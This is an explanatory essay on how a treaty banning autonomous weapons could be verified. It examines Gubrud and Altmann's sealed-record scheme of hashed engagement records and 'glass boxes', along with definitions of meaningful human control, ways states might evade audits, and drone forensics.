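ICRAC's website dates the post 14 April 2014, but the year is almost certainly wrong. The post refers to an "ongoing" CCW meeting of experts. The 2014 meeting ran from 13 to 16 May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014), and the next ran from 13 to 17 April 2015, according to Robohub's *Live tweets from UN #CCWUN debate on lethal autonomous weapons* (2015). Gubrud gave ICRAC's opening statement on the first day of the 2015 meeting. The post also places the work on the 2013 paper "two years ago", which fits April 2015. The authors wrote that questions about verifiability had begun to come up at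 the Geneva meeting, but they did not say who raised them.

### What the commander and the operator must do

The 2013 paper requires a commander with authority over each attack and an operator in control of the weapon. One person may fill both roles. The commander needs enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians, to judge whether the military objective outweighs the harm to civilians, and to obey the other laws of war. The commander must make these judgements "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must hold fire if the information is insufficient.

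Taken literally, that condition would forbid most attacks by remotely operated aircraft, because a radar or thermal camera produces a usable picture only after a computer has processed the signal. Gubrud and Altmann presumably meant to exclude software that tells the commander what an object is. A treaty would need to distinguish between these two kinds of processing, and the distinction would be hard to apply when software has already put a box around a truck on the screen and labelled it a missile launcher.

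The operator must have enough control to make unintended attacks nearly impossible, and must refuse to use a weapon that does not provide that control. When the system shows several possible targets, the treaty could require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to select one, and another to start the attack. The system might also ask for confirmation. Gubrud and Altmann suggested the treaty might prohibit control through a brain-computer interface, which may involve no visible action. Neither the operator nor the commander could escape responsibility by blaming the system's technical limits.

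The commander and operator must also both be identifiable. Each would have a personal code, perhaps in a physical key that the weapon needs to work. For each attack, a state would have to show who the commander and operator were, what information they had, which actions selected the target and started the attack, and that those actions came before the weapon fired. Recording equipment can capture most of this, but it cannot show that the commander reached a judgement without relying on the machine's assessment.

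### The Pentagon's definition of selection

Gubrud and Altmann illustrated the need for such detail with the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, which leaves the selection of a semi-autonomous weapon's targets to an operator. The directive defined selection as determining that "an individual target or a specific group of targets" was to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image, whether saying "Go" is enough if the screen shows only one group, and whether a conscious decision would count if the operator used a brain-computer interface.

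The Pentagon issued a revised directive on 25 January 2023, the first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The definition still depends on the meaning of "select". A military can manage with a loose definition because its own officials interpret it, but treaty inspectors need an act they can recognise in another country's records.

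### Definitions of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organization named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, pointed out that existing law assumes human control over weapons but never explicitly requires it.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined the strengths and weaknesses of meaningful human control in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). According to the summary in CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), the institute called the concept an approach to the discussion but not a solution. It thought the concept covered two narrower ideas: that a weapon should comply with the law predictably, and that any use of lethal force should match what a human intended. Article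 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) listed four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user must have accurate information, humans must be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

Noel Sharkey, ICRAC's chair, gave a more demanding definition in a 2018 paper for the GGE, one of ICRAC's *Working Papers*. He wrote that a commander or operator should be fully aware of the situation in the target area when starting an attack, notice and respond to changes, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to call it off quickly. Sharkey derived these conditions from psychology. He wrote that fast, automatic thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence, so a man shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats may look like an enemy. Deliberate thinking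 can correct the mistake, but stress and time pressure easily disrupt it.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini examined what makes control "meaningful" in another ICRAC working paper in August 2019. Sauer cited them in arguing that no single standard fits every weapon. In his view, a frigate's combat system that fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles, for short periods on the open sea, remains under human control even while it selects and engages targets by itself. But with an AI-assisted tank gun in a city, a human who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell. Sauer distinguished control through a weapon's design, which requires a minimum standard for how human and machine interact, from control in use, which depends on the circumstances.

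Inspectors could check some of these requirements much more easily than others.

| Requirement | What records could show |
|---|---|
| Accountable people | The identity codes of the operator and commander |
| A deliberate order | The commands, their times and a video of the operator's hands |
| Adequate information | What the console displayed, but not what the operator noticed |
| Time to deliberate | How long the target was on the screen before the command |
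| Ability to call off the attack | Whether the communication link worked, and any command to abort |
| Predictable technology | Little from one attack; more from tests and from comparing many orders with their results |
| Active, independent thought | Nothing directly |

Some of this evidence depends on a weapon's design, so a single recording cannot replace technical tests. For example, a video can show an abort button on the console, but not whether the button would have worked.

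### Four hard cases

An operator might see eight tanks on a road, mark the whole column and give a single "go". Under the Pentagon's 2012 wording, the operator would have selected "a specific group of targets". The 2013 paper is less clear. Its main obligation requires a human to select the target for each use of force, but its standards for the operator's console also mention "target groups". Gubrud's essay is stricter and requires an accountable person for each decision to use force against a particular person or object at a particular time and place.

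A reasonable test is whether the group of targets was fixed when the operator gave the command. If the weapons could attack only the eight tanks on the screen, a human chose every target, even if the software chose the order. If the command also covered any tanks the software might find in a nearby wood, the software chose some of the targets. Investigators could compare the recorded image with the wreckage. A ninth destroyed vehicle would suggest that a weapon had malfunctioned or picked a target itself.

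In the second case, a machine suggests a target and the operator approves it two seconds later. A human has given an order, and it would be on record. Sharkey still considered this form of control unacceptable because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it. He cited an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

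An operator who approves a target two seconds after the system suggests it may already have watched the same building for forty minutes, so the interval alone could mislead an investigator. The 2013 paper proposed keeping a "time slice" that covers the commands and the moments immediately before them. A recording that short might not show whether the operator had studied the target before approving it, so the treaty would have to require a longer one.

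If the machine will attack unless the operator objects within two seconds, the operator's silence is not a decision to attack. Sharkey rejected this arrangement too, citing the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Under the 2013 rules, the lack of a command to attack would clearly show a violation, unless the weapon was exempt as a defensive system.

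Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, raise a different problem. A person launches the Israeli Harpy and chooses the area and the kind of target, but the munition then searches for radar signals and attacks their source without human supervision, so nobody chooses the particular radar it hits. The Harpy differs in this respect from a heat-seeking missile, which Gubrud and Altmann were willing to exempt as merely automatic. A pilot normally fires a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft already in view, whereas a Harpy's target may not have switched on its radar when the munition was launched.

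Gubrud considered the argument that a commander who knows a weapon's limits can accept responsibility for its mistakes, as commanders do when they send soldiers into battle. He rejected it for circumstances the commander cannot fully anticipate, even if the weapon is limited to a certain area and period, and he called accepting responsibility in advance a "mere pretense". In his view, no human decided on the Harpy's attack. The record would confirm this, because it would contain a launch order but no order to attack that radar. If the munition instead sent video to an operator who approved the final target, the record could show a human decision. Altmann noted that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack would need a somewhat different recording scheme.

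In the fourth case, a missile-defence gun in automatic mode, the treaty would deliberately permit a machine to fire without a human decision on each target. The Berlin Statement allowed for exceptions where automation had long been customary or was necessary to protect life from immediate threats. Gubrud later added that such guns should normally be off, that crews should activate them only on warning of an attack, and that supervisors should answer for failing to stop a gun when they had information that it was making an error. Sauer also accepted these guns, but he counted them as under human control, whereas Gubrud and Altmann treated them as exceptions to the rule.

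A record from such a gun could show who switched it on, what warning the crew had received, and whether anyone tried to stop it. Radar data might also show whether the target was an incoming missile or a passing aircraft, which matters because the exemption covers only defence against munitions. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted these guns to have technical safeguards to verify that a named commander and operator were in charge. In 2024 Altmann still listed the inclusion of automatic close-in defences among the questions needing research.

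### A click without judgement

An operator could satisfy the record requirement without thinking. Article 36 (2014) gave the example of a person who has no information except a light and presses a "fire button" whenever it comes on. Such a person is part of the weapon system but does not meaningfully control it. If the treaty required only a button press, an armed force could comply by hiring people to press buttons.

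Records cannot show that an operator exercised judgement, but they can show whether it was possible. An operator who had no image of the target, or who approved a hundred attacks in a minute, cannot have exercised serious judgement. Many records together would also reveal an operator who accepts every suggestion, including obvious mistakes. Courts similarly infer what people knew and intended from outward evidence. A pilot in a cockpit can also release a bomb without much thought. Gubrud argued that, in practice, only the possibility of later review regulates any commander's judgement about excessive harm to civilians, and that this possibility gives commanders a reason to think carefully.

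This reply works well against an armed force that makes judgement impossible, but less well against one that merely discourages it. If the treaty required operators to wait ten seconds before approving a target, a bored operator could wait ten seconds and then approve it without thinking. Armed forces could test for this by inserting false suggestions into exercises and counting how many their operators reject, as airport authorities test X-ray screeners with images of fictitious weapons. The results would be useful evidence, although operators who expected a test might be more careful than they would be in a war.

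The importance of an operator approving an attack without judgement depends on the reason for the ban. Such an approval defeats the purpose if the objection is to a machine deciding to kill a human, but if the main fear is a war at machine speed, it still provides some protection because it takes time. If each of 20 operators needs ten seconds per attack, they can order 120 attacks a minute, and a swarm of 500 drones needs more than four minutes to attack once with every drone. If the rule on group targets lets one approval cover 25 drones, the same operators can order all 500 attacks in ten seconds, so the rule affects the risk of escalation as well as the quality of each decision.

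## How sealed records of each attack would work

Under the 2013 scheme, a state that carries out an attack keeps a recording of how its people ordered it. The treaty organization receives only the time of the order and a hash of the recording, which works as a digital seal. If someone later alleges the weapon acted by itself, the state releases the recording and the organization checks it against the hash. A second device, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires so that investigators can compare the times of the order and the shot.

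### Recording the order

Gubrud and Altmann wanted the record of each attack to begin at the operator's console, with the video and other data on the operator's screen and a second video of the operator's hands on the controls. The console would also log the commands it received and the identity codes from physical keys that the operator and commander would have to guard at all times.

No single item proves that a person ordered the attack. The command log shows that the console received an order to attack, but a program could have produced that order. The video of the operator's hands shows a person acting at that moment, and the keys indicate who it was, unless somebody lent or stole one. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aimed for a trail of evidence that would be hard to forge.

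The engagement record covers only the period around the order to attack. In the 2013 version, it ends with the order, but in 2024 Altmann extended it to shortly afterwards. The extra seconds might show an operator trying to call off the attack. A treaty would also need a fixed rule for when the record begins, because a state that could choose the starting point after the event might leave out moments that reflected badly on it.

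### The two glass boxes

A device at the console stores the hash of the engagement record and the time of the command, which together form the use of force identifier. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a glass box, in contrast to a black box, because everyone would know its hardware and software. This openness would let the state confirm that the device cannot pass on its video, and let inspectors confirm that it stores the correct hash and time.

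The weapon also carries a glass box, which has to detect when the weapon launches a missile or fires a gun. The box can use its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both. A separate sensor would be harder to deceive, since a state that wanted to hide a shot could suppress the weapon's signal. The box stores the time of the shot and a hash of data that the weapon generated. The data stay on the weapon until its owner downloads them.

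Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends its identifier over the weapon's ordinary communication link, and the box on the weapon stores a copy. Gubrud and Altmann reasoned that this copy would show that the weapon had been in contact with that console at the time. They did not mention storing when the identifier arrived. Without a recorded time, the copy would show only that the weapon and console had been in contact at some point before the next inspection, so a drone that had attacked by itself could receive an identifier on its way home.

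### The checks in symbols

Let *R* be the engagement record, *H* the hash function, *t_c* the time of the command to attack and *t_w* the time at which the weapon fired. The identifier is

*U* = (*H*(*R*), *t_c*).

The weapon's glass box stores *U* and its own entry, (*H*(*W*), *t_w*), where *W* stands for the data from the weapon. During an inquiry the state releases a record *R′* and claims that it is the original *R*. The treaty organization makes three checks:

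1. *H*(*R′*) = *H*(*R*), so the released record is the one that the state sealed.
2. *t_c* < *t_w*, so the order came before the shot.
3. *U* is in the weapon's glass box, so the weapon had contact with the console.

If the state also releases the weapon's data, the organization can check them against *H*(*W*) in the same way.

The organization needs only the hash of *R* for the first check. The chance that an altered file would happen to have the same 256-bit hash is about one in 10⁷⁷.

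The second check is less exact because it compares times from two clocks. If the weapon fires 1.5 seconds after the command but its clock is two seconds slow, a lawful attack will appear to have started before anyone ordered it. The boxes would need a common time source, and the treaty would have to state how much error inspectors should tolerate.

### One attack, worked through

The attack and hashes below are invented, and the hashes have 8 characters instead of 64. An operator watches three trucks through an armed drone's camera and orders an attack on the second.

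| Time | Event | Location of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00.0 | The record begins, with three trucks on the screen | Engagement record |
| 14:02:41.2 | The operator marks truck 2 | Engagement record |
| 14:02:52.6 | The operator orders the attack (*t_c*) | Engagement record and console's glass box |
| 14:02:54.1 | A missile leaves the drone (*t_w*) | Weapon's glass box |
| 14:03:00.0 | The record ends, and its hash is 7c1ea94f | Console's glass box |
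| 14:03:01.3 | The identifier (7c1ea94f, 14:02:52.6) reaches the drone | Weapon's glass box |

Seven months later, the treaty organization asks for the record. The state hands over the file, whose hash is still 7c1ea94f. The command came 1.5 seconds before the shot, and the drone's box contains the identifier. The record passes all three checks, so investigators can watch the video and judge how much the operator could see.

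Suppose the missile hit truck 3, which was carrying refugees, although the operator had marked truck 2. The state would rather blame a careless operator than admit that the software switched targets. Before releasing the record, a technician changes one line of the command log from "select 2" to "select 3". The characters 2 and 3 differ by a single bit in the usual computer code for text, and the rest of the file is unchanged. But the file's hash is now b2d80536, so the treaty organization rejects it.

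The technician has no practical way to restore the match by adjusting something harmless, such as the colour of a few pixels. But investigators cannot tell from the mismatch which part of the file has changed. A damaged disk would produce the same result as a forged command, so the state would have a chance to explain the mismatch or supply an intact copy.

The other two checks can fail even when the record is genuine. If the missile had left the drone at 14:02:50.0, the order would have come 2.6 seconds too late to cause the shot. If the drone's box recorded the shot but no identifier, the communication link may have broken down, or perhaps no one at a console with a glass box ordered the attack.

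### Inspections and inquiries

States would have to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organization. Its inspectors would visit periodically, download the contents of the glass boxes, and confirm that the boxes worked and were installed correctly. They could then check the recorded shots against the identifiers before seeing any secret data. Each shot in a weapon's box should have an identifier with a slightly earlier time, so if a drone's box contained nine shots and eight identifiers, inspectors could ask why one was missing.

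The records would normally stay closed. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that the organization request a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. In a later post, they added that it might also have a quota of random requests, to check compliance continuously.

Some grounds for suspicion are visible on the battlefield. Altmann mentioned reactions that seem too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, looked for similar signs in drone forensics, the examination of recovered drones and their data. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), he explained that a missing receiver in a captured drone would be strong evidence of autonomy. He did not discuss sealed records, but such a finding could justify requesting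 one.

Random requests would help against a state whose records look complete from the outside. Suppose 10 of 500 records are defective, perhaps because the screen showed the operator no image of the target. If the organization requests 50 records at random, it has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one of the ten. It would also receive dozens of records of lawful attacks, each containing some military information, so states would probably accept only a small quota.

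A state could refuse to release a record, and the 2013 scheme sets no automatic penalty for refusing. For serious strategic concerns, Gubrud and Altmann listed private talks with the suspected state, formal consultations under the treaty, an appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, withdrawal from the treaty. The hash would make a refusal harder to excuse, because a state whose console has issued an identifier can hardly claim that it never made a record, though it could still say that it had lost the file. An innocent state has a reason to cooperate, because a verified record can refute a false accusation.

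### Who holds the data

The scheme gives the treaty organization very little to lose.

| Material | Ordinary holder | Access for the treaty organization |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and hand videos, commands, identity codes | The state | Only what the state releases in an inquiry |
| Data from the weapon | The weapon, then the state | Only what the state releases in an inquiry |
| Identifiers | The glass boxes and the treaty organization | From the first download |
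| Weapon software | The state | None |

The state's archive of engagement records would be far larger than the organization's list of identifiers. For example, if an identifier consists of a 32-byte SHA-256 hash and a time stamp of perhaps 8 bytes, the identifiers for 500 attacks fill 20 kB, about as much as ten pages of plain text. If each engagement record consists mainly of one minute of video at 5 megabits per second, it takes up 37.5 MB, and the 500 records take up about 19 GB, more than 900,000 times as much as the list. The entries from the weapons' boxes would add to the list, but it would still be tiny.

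This division was meant to make the scheme acceptable to armed forces. Altmann wrote that watching attacks as they happened would be too intrusive, since it could hinder military action and give enemies a way to get useful information. With sealed records, the organization would never hold combat video that a spy could steal. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that anyone who broke into its database would find only "strings of gibberish".

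Unlike the hashes, the time stamps are readable. A list of 500 times shows which days a state attacked and at what pace, and if the organization sorts the list by console, it may also show which units were busy. Times from the previous night might be sensitive, though older ones would seldom matter much. One remedy would be to move the time from the downloaded identifier into the data covered by the hash. The state would then reveal the time only when it released the record, but inspectors could no longer match orders with shots during a routine visit.

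Gubrud and Altmann also wanted a state to be able to reveal selected details during an inquiry, but they did not work out how. If a single hash covers the whole record, the organization needs the whole record to check it. A standard technique called a Merkle tree solves this problem. The state divides the record into parts, for example the screen video *R₁*, the hand video *R₂*, the command log *R₃* and the identity codes *R₄*. It hashes each part separately and then hashes the four results together:

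*h* = *H*(*H*(*R₁*), *H*(*R₂*), *H*(*R₃*), *H*(*R₄*)).

The glass box stores *h*. To prove what the commands were without showing the videos, the state releases *R₃* and the hashes of the other three parts. The organization computes *H*(*R₃*), combines it with the other three hashes and checks that the result equals *h*. The state should add a long random number to each part before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the short, predictable command log and check the guess against its hash. A state could use this method to hide how sharp its cameras are, but investigators who never saw the screen video could not judge whether the operator had enough information.

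### Changes in 2019 and 2024

Gubrud's diagram of the scheme, which Altmann reprinted in 2024, comes from a 2014 presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The board is a group of 15 experts, most of whom have a government background. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots names Gubrud and Peter Asaro in its account of its members' briefings to the board.

Five years later, Altmann summarised the method in two paragraphs of *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter in the proceedings of a German conference on artificial intelligence. Black boxes under national control would record the data at the ground station and on the vehicle. The glass boxes would regularly transmit hashes of the data to the treaty organization, whereas under the 2013 proposal inspectors would have collected them during visits. The organization would later request selected records, at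 random or after a challenge. Altmann admitted that the effort "would not be negligible" and that the scheme would need more cooperation than inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

The chapter also raised the possibility of using a blockchain, a list in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one and of which many parties usually keep copies. Linking the entries would be useful inside a glass box. If the hash in each identifier also covered the previous identifier, nobody could delete an attack from the middle of the list without invalidating every later entry. Keeping many copies matters less when all members trust the treaty organization to keep the list, and it would reveal the times of attacks to more parties.

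In November 2019, Altmann gave written evidence to the arms control subcommittee of the German parliament. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (Altmann 2019) focuses on the danger of unintended war and Germany's narrow definition of autonomous weapons. It mentions the sealed records only in a footnote citing the 2013 paper, so legislators who read only the main text would not have learned that anyone had proposed a way to verify a ban.

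The 2024 version is the most detailed of the later ones. In it, Altmann suggested that control stations could copy the contents of their glass boxes to a national server, from which the treaty organization would download them through a secure channel. Frequent downloads would give a state less time to falsify records, an advantage Altmann did not mention. Until the organization has the hash, a state that managed to tamper with the glass box could replace both the record and its seal. Daily downloads would limit the time for doing so to a day at most, whereas a state inspected every six months might have half a year. However, the organization would also hold much more recent attack times.

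He also proposed a delay before any record is released. The organization would wait until the data no longer mattered for the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. A shorter delay would suit a treaty whose members fear a sudden violation, but no state is likely to release video of its tactics during a campaign.

Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure, because their glass box would be lost. Altmann wanted such a weapon to send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would store the data, compute the hashes for both the console and the weapon, and keep both hashes. Inspectors would have no second box to examine, and the quality of the evidence from the weapon would depend on how long its link to the station lasted.

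This variant may now matter more than the original design. A Reaper returns after an attack, so inspectors can examine its glass box, but many of the drones used in the war in Ukraine do not return. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Even a million attacks would produce a manageable amount of data, since their identifiers would fill 40 MB. Registering a million cheap drones and fitting each with a glass box would be much harder, so inspectors would probably have to concentrate on these weapons' control stations.

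In 2024 Altmann was also more optimistic about the cost, calling it negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, he wrote, and the software for hashing and secure transmission is widely used. They would still have to add the glass boxes and the means of reading them. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

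States could use the records even without a ban. Altmann suggested using them as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals judge one another's conduct. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. After a border incident, for example, a state could show its neighbour that a human had ordered the shot and that no machine had started the exchange. Altmann left open whether states would one day release their records to the world or to their own citizens.

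### No published test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype, simulation or test of the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann presented it as initial thinking and "not the final word". In 2019 Altmann wrote that the details still needed research, development and testing, and he listed a test implementation among the projects that AI and robotics researchers might take up. He called for development and testing again in 2024. The scheme may have gone untested partly because few people knew of it. Gubrud and Altmann remarked that their paper had not received wide recognition.

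Nuclear verification specialists have built a related prototype, which hashes inspection photographs so that inspectors can later confirm that their hosts have not altered them. In March 2026 students flew a drone with a blockchain recorder built into a microprocessor. The recorder kept working in flight despite vibration, limited power and a varying signal, according to the University of Southampton's *Student engineers achieve world-first in blockchain black box for drones* (2026). This is encouraging for the glass box on the weapon, which would have to work under similar conditions. But the 2013 scheme is meant to connect a human order at a console with a shot from a weapon, and a flight recorder of this kind does not do that.

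A more ambitious idea would build the guarantee into the chip that runs a drone's AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure devices that could verify how a military system makes decisions, or even enforce rules on it, but calls the idea "still quite speculative". Sealed records need much less new technology because they don't change the weapon's computer.

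Altmann thought computer scientists could begin by simulating the glass boxes, the algorithms and the communication with the treaty organization. The simulations could show how often a lost link or an inaccurate clock makes a lawful attack look suspicious. If one attack in a hundred failed a check for such reasons, a war with 10,000 attacks would produce 100 false alarms, and a real violation could easily go unnoticed among them. Altmann also wanted researchers to study systematically how a state might cheat. Trials with real weapons would have to come later, because they require governments' cooperation.

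## What a matching record proves and what it leaves open

If a released record matches its hash, investigators know that nobody has altered it since the glass box sealed it. This guarantee of integrity is the main strength of the 2013 scheme. Investigators still have to ask whether the record shows what happened (truth), whether the operator's command made the weapon fire (causation), and whether every attack has a record (completeness). The scheme provides partial evidence of truth and causation but very little of completeness, so a state that wanted to cheat would probably leave attacks unrecorded instead of forging records.

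### Integrity

A state could also cheat by preparing two versions of an attack record in advance and making their hashes agree. After sealing the record, it could decide which version to release. This is easier than finding a second file to match an existing hash, because the forger can adjust both files. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. Nobody has published such a method for SHA-256, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need a procedure for replacing its hash function.

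A state that releases only part of a record needs to hash each part separately, and short parts would be easy to guess from their hashes unless random data was added. Suppose a state releases the screen video but gives only the hash of the command log. The log contains a target number from 1 to 50, the time of marking to a tenth of a second within one minute, and the time of the order, which the identifier already reveals. That leaves 50 × 600 = 30,000 possible logs. A laptop can hash them all in less than a second and find the one that matches. Including a random 128-bit number in the log would make this search infeasible.

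### Truth

The hash would also match if the record was false when the state sealed it. For example, a technician could play an old recording on the operator's screen. The separate videos, commands and codes make forgery a lot of work, but the same state produces all of them.

Forging a record is difficult mainly because the state has to invent it before the treaty organization receives the hash. At that point the state does not know which attacks will be disputed or what other evidence will turn up. A resident's phone video might later show rain on a street that looks dry on the operator's screen. A state may be able to forge one record to hide one planned crime, but forging thousands that agree with evidence nobody has seen yet would be much harder.

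This protection does not work against a staged approval, in which everything on the video is genuine. The weapon picks a target, the console displays it, and a soldier presses the button because he has orders to press it every time. Only the soldier, his superiors or an intercepted order could reveal the arrangement. The state could also tell him to decline a few targets so that a long series of records would not look suspicious.

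### Causation

An order must come before the shot to have caused it, but an order that came before it may have had no effect. Suppose a drone's software selects a truck at 14:02:50 and will fire about four seconds later whatever anyone does. An operator who presses the button at 14:02:52.6 would still produce a record that passes every check.

Investigators would need to know what the weapon does when the operator does not press the button, but the scheme seals records only of attacks. A treaty could also require sealed records of targets that an operator marked and then chose not to attack. If operators declined 40 targets in a year and the drone fired at none of them, it probably needed an operator's command to fire, at least in the mode it was using.

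The delay between order and shot also helps show whether the order caused the shot. If 500 shots all follow their orders by 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, coincidence is a poor explanation. If the delays range from zero to nine seconds, the variation needs an explanation, such as the time the drone took to turn towards its target. A staged approval, in which the command causes the shot but the soldier exercises no judgement, could also produce regular delays.

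These comparisons depend on clocks that the owner might tamper with. Setting the console's clock back by five seconds would make a late approval look early. Clocks also drift without tampering. A good small quartz clock might gain a millionth of a second every second, which would make it about 0.09 seconds fast after a day and 16 seconds fast after six months. Keeping the boxes on a common time would be difficult in a war, because armies routinely jam satellite navigation, the obvious source for it.

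Gubrud and Altmann relied on the open design of the boxes and on inspectors' visits to prevent tampering. An inspector can compare a box's clock with a reliable one, but a clock set back for one afternoon may be correct again by the visit. The box would therefore have to log every adjustment to its clock.

Sending part of the evidence earlier would reduce the dependence on clocks. In the 2013 design, the identifier goes to the weapon after the attack. The console's box could instead send a short authenticated code with the command, and the weapon's box could store that code before it records the shot. The order of the two entries in that one device would then show whether the command or the shot came first. This requires a working radio link, and neither the 2013 paper nor Altmann's later article explains how to treat a link that fails between the order and the attack.

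### Completeness

A state could avoid all these checks by keeping some weapons off the register. Such a weapon has no glass box, its console issues no identifiers, and the treaty organization has no record to request. Gubrud and Altmann expected inspections and national intelligence to deter this because the risk would outweigh any "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The benefits look less hypothetical after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine. Intelligence agencies might find a large secret programme but miss fifty modified drones in a warehouse.

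Altmann added that states should exchange information about their remotely operated weapons, including their size, and accept observers at manoeuvres. These measures would reveal an undeclared type, but they would reveal an undeclared aircraft of a declared type only if inspectors recorded serial numbers.

Random audits of the sealed records cannot find a missing one. Let *f* be the share of registered attacks that break the rule, *s* the chance that an investigator who opens such a record recognises the breach, and *n* the number of records opened. The probability of finding at least one breach is approximately

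*P* = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ.

If 5% of registered attacks break the rule and every breach is recognisable, 60 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one breach. That chance falls quickly if breaches are rarer or harder to recognise.

| Breaches among registered attacks | Share of breaches recognisable from the record | Chance that 60 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
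| 5% | Half | 78% |
| 5% | One in ten | 26% |
| 1% | All | 45% |
| None, because every breach is unregistered | Not applicable | 0% |

More checks raise the chance of finding a breach in every row except the last. If 1% of registered attacks are in breach, about 300 checks bring the chance back to 95%. If all breaches are unregistered, the organization could open every record it knows of and find nothing wrong.

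A state can lower its chance of being caught by hiding only some of its forbidden attacks. Suppose it carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them forbidden. If it registers all 1,000, the audit has a 95% chance of finding a breach. If it leaves out 40 of the forbidden attacks, only 10 remain among 960 records, and the chance drops to about 47%.

Refusals weaken an audit in a similar way. If 5% of records are in breach, 60 checks will select three bad ones on average. A state that could withhold three records without consequences, blaming a damaged disk each time, could conceal every breach among the selected records in about 65% of such audits. To prevent this, a treaty would probably have to count a withheld record as a failed check, perhaps with a small allowance for genuine accidents.

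When an enemy shoots down a registered drone, its glass box is usually lost with it, so a state could also hide an awkward entry by falsely reporting that the drone was shot down. Altmann's variant for self-destroying weapons, which keeps both hashes at the control station, might help here, but he left the rules for such weapons to further research.

The side that was attacked can reveal some gaps in the record, because it knows when the attacks happened. If a depot explodes at 14:03 and the attacker's identifiers include no order near that time, the organization has grounds for an inquiry. But times alone are not enough in a large war, because with 1,000 registered attacks a day, one occurs every 86 seconds on average, and an unregistered attack would nearly always fall within a few minutes of a registered one. Gubrud and Altmann mentioned in passing that the records might be tied to places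 as well as times. Places would make the comparison much more useful, but states would be more reluctant to disclose them.

### Evidence from the battlefield

A state's records cannot show what the state left out, so investigators also need evidence that it does not control. Kallenborn argued that arms control should look at how weapons behave in combat, since building a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. His 2025 essay derives from "Sherlock Drone", a *RUSI Journal* article by Kallenborn and Plichta that presents the forensic examination of drones as an emerging method for law enforcement and for national and global security.

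A fast reaction is one sign of autonomy. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and much longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to attack it. The radio link adds a further delay. A drone that turns to attack a truck 0.3 seconds after the truck leaves a tunnel has probably acted by itself, unless an operator marked the truck earlier. Observers need a good sensor in the right place to measure such a short interval. The drone's owner could also hide the sign by programming a five-second pause, but would lose much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

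The size of an attack can also suggest autonomy, since twenty operators are unlikely to be steering 300 drones one by one. Kallenborn cautioned that an attack by drones following preset GPS routes can look similar, although few people want to ban that kind of navigation. He thought it more useful to check whether the drones respond to unexpected events. If a column of vehicles scatters and the drones split up to follow it, preset routes cannot explain the attack, though each operator may have marked several vehicles beforehand.

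Armies lose so many drones that investigators should have plenty of wrecks to examine. A wreck may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. A missing radio receiver is strong evidence of autonomy, but a chip designed for artificial intelligence is not, because it may only help the drone steer towards a target that a human chose. Kallenborn took the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a weapon had no autonomous capability. That conclusion is too strong for weapons that recognise targets in simpler ways, such as the Harpy, which searches for radar signals and does not need to interpret pictures.

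Kallenborn did not expect forensics to settle every case. Investigators often have reference data for commercial drones and can compare a wreck with a known model, but they rarely have such data for military drones. Military drones may also encrypt their data or self-destruct.

Gubrud and Altmann's register would make this work easier, because investigators would not always have to prove autonomy. A wreck without a glass box, or with a serial number missing from the register, would be enough to show a violation. However, the enemy usually finds the wreck and could remove the box before calling the inspectors.

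Altmann also suggested collecting information from witnesses and searching the internet. A witness on the ground may know how many drones came, when they attacked and what they did, but cannot see whether a person a hundred kilometres away triggered the attack. Operators, engineers and commanders can say more. Kallenborn included intercepted orders and military doctrine among the possible evidence, though doctrine shows only what an armed force planned to do.

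### The Kargu-2 in Libya

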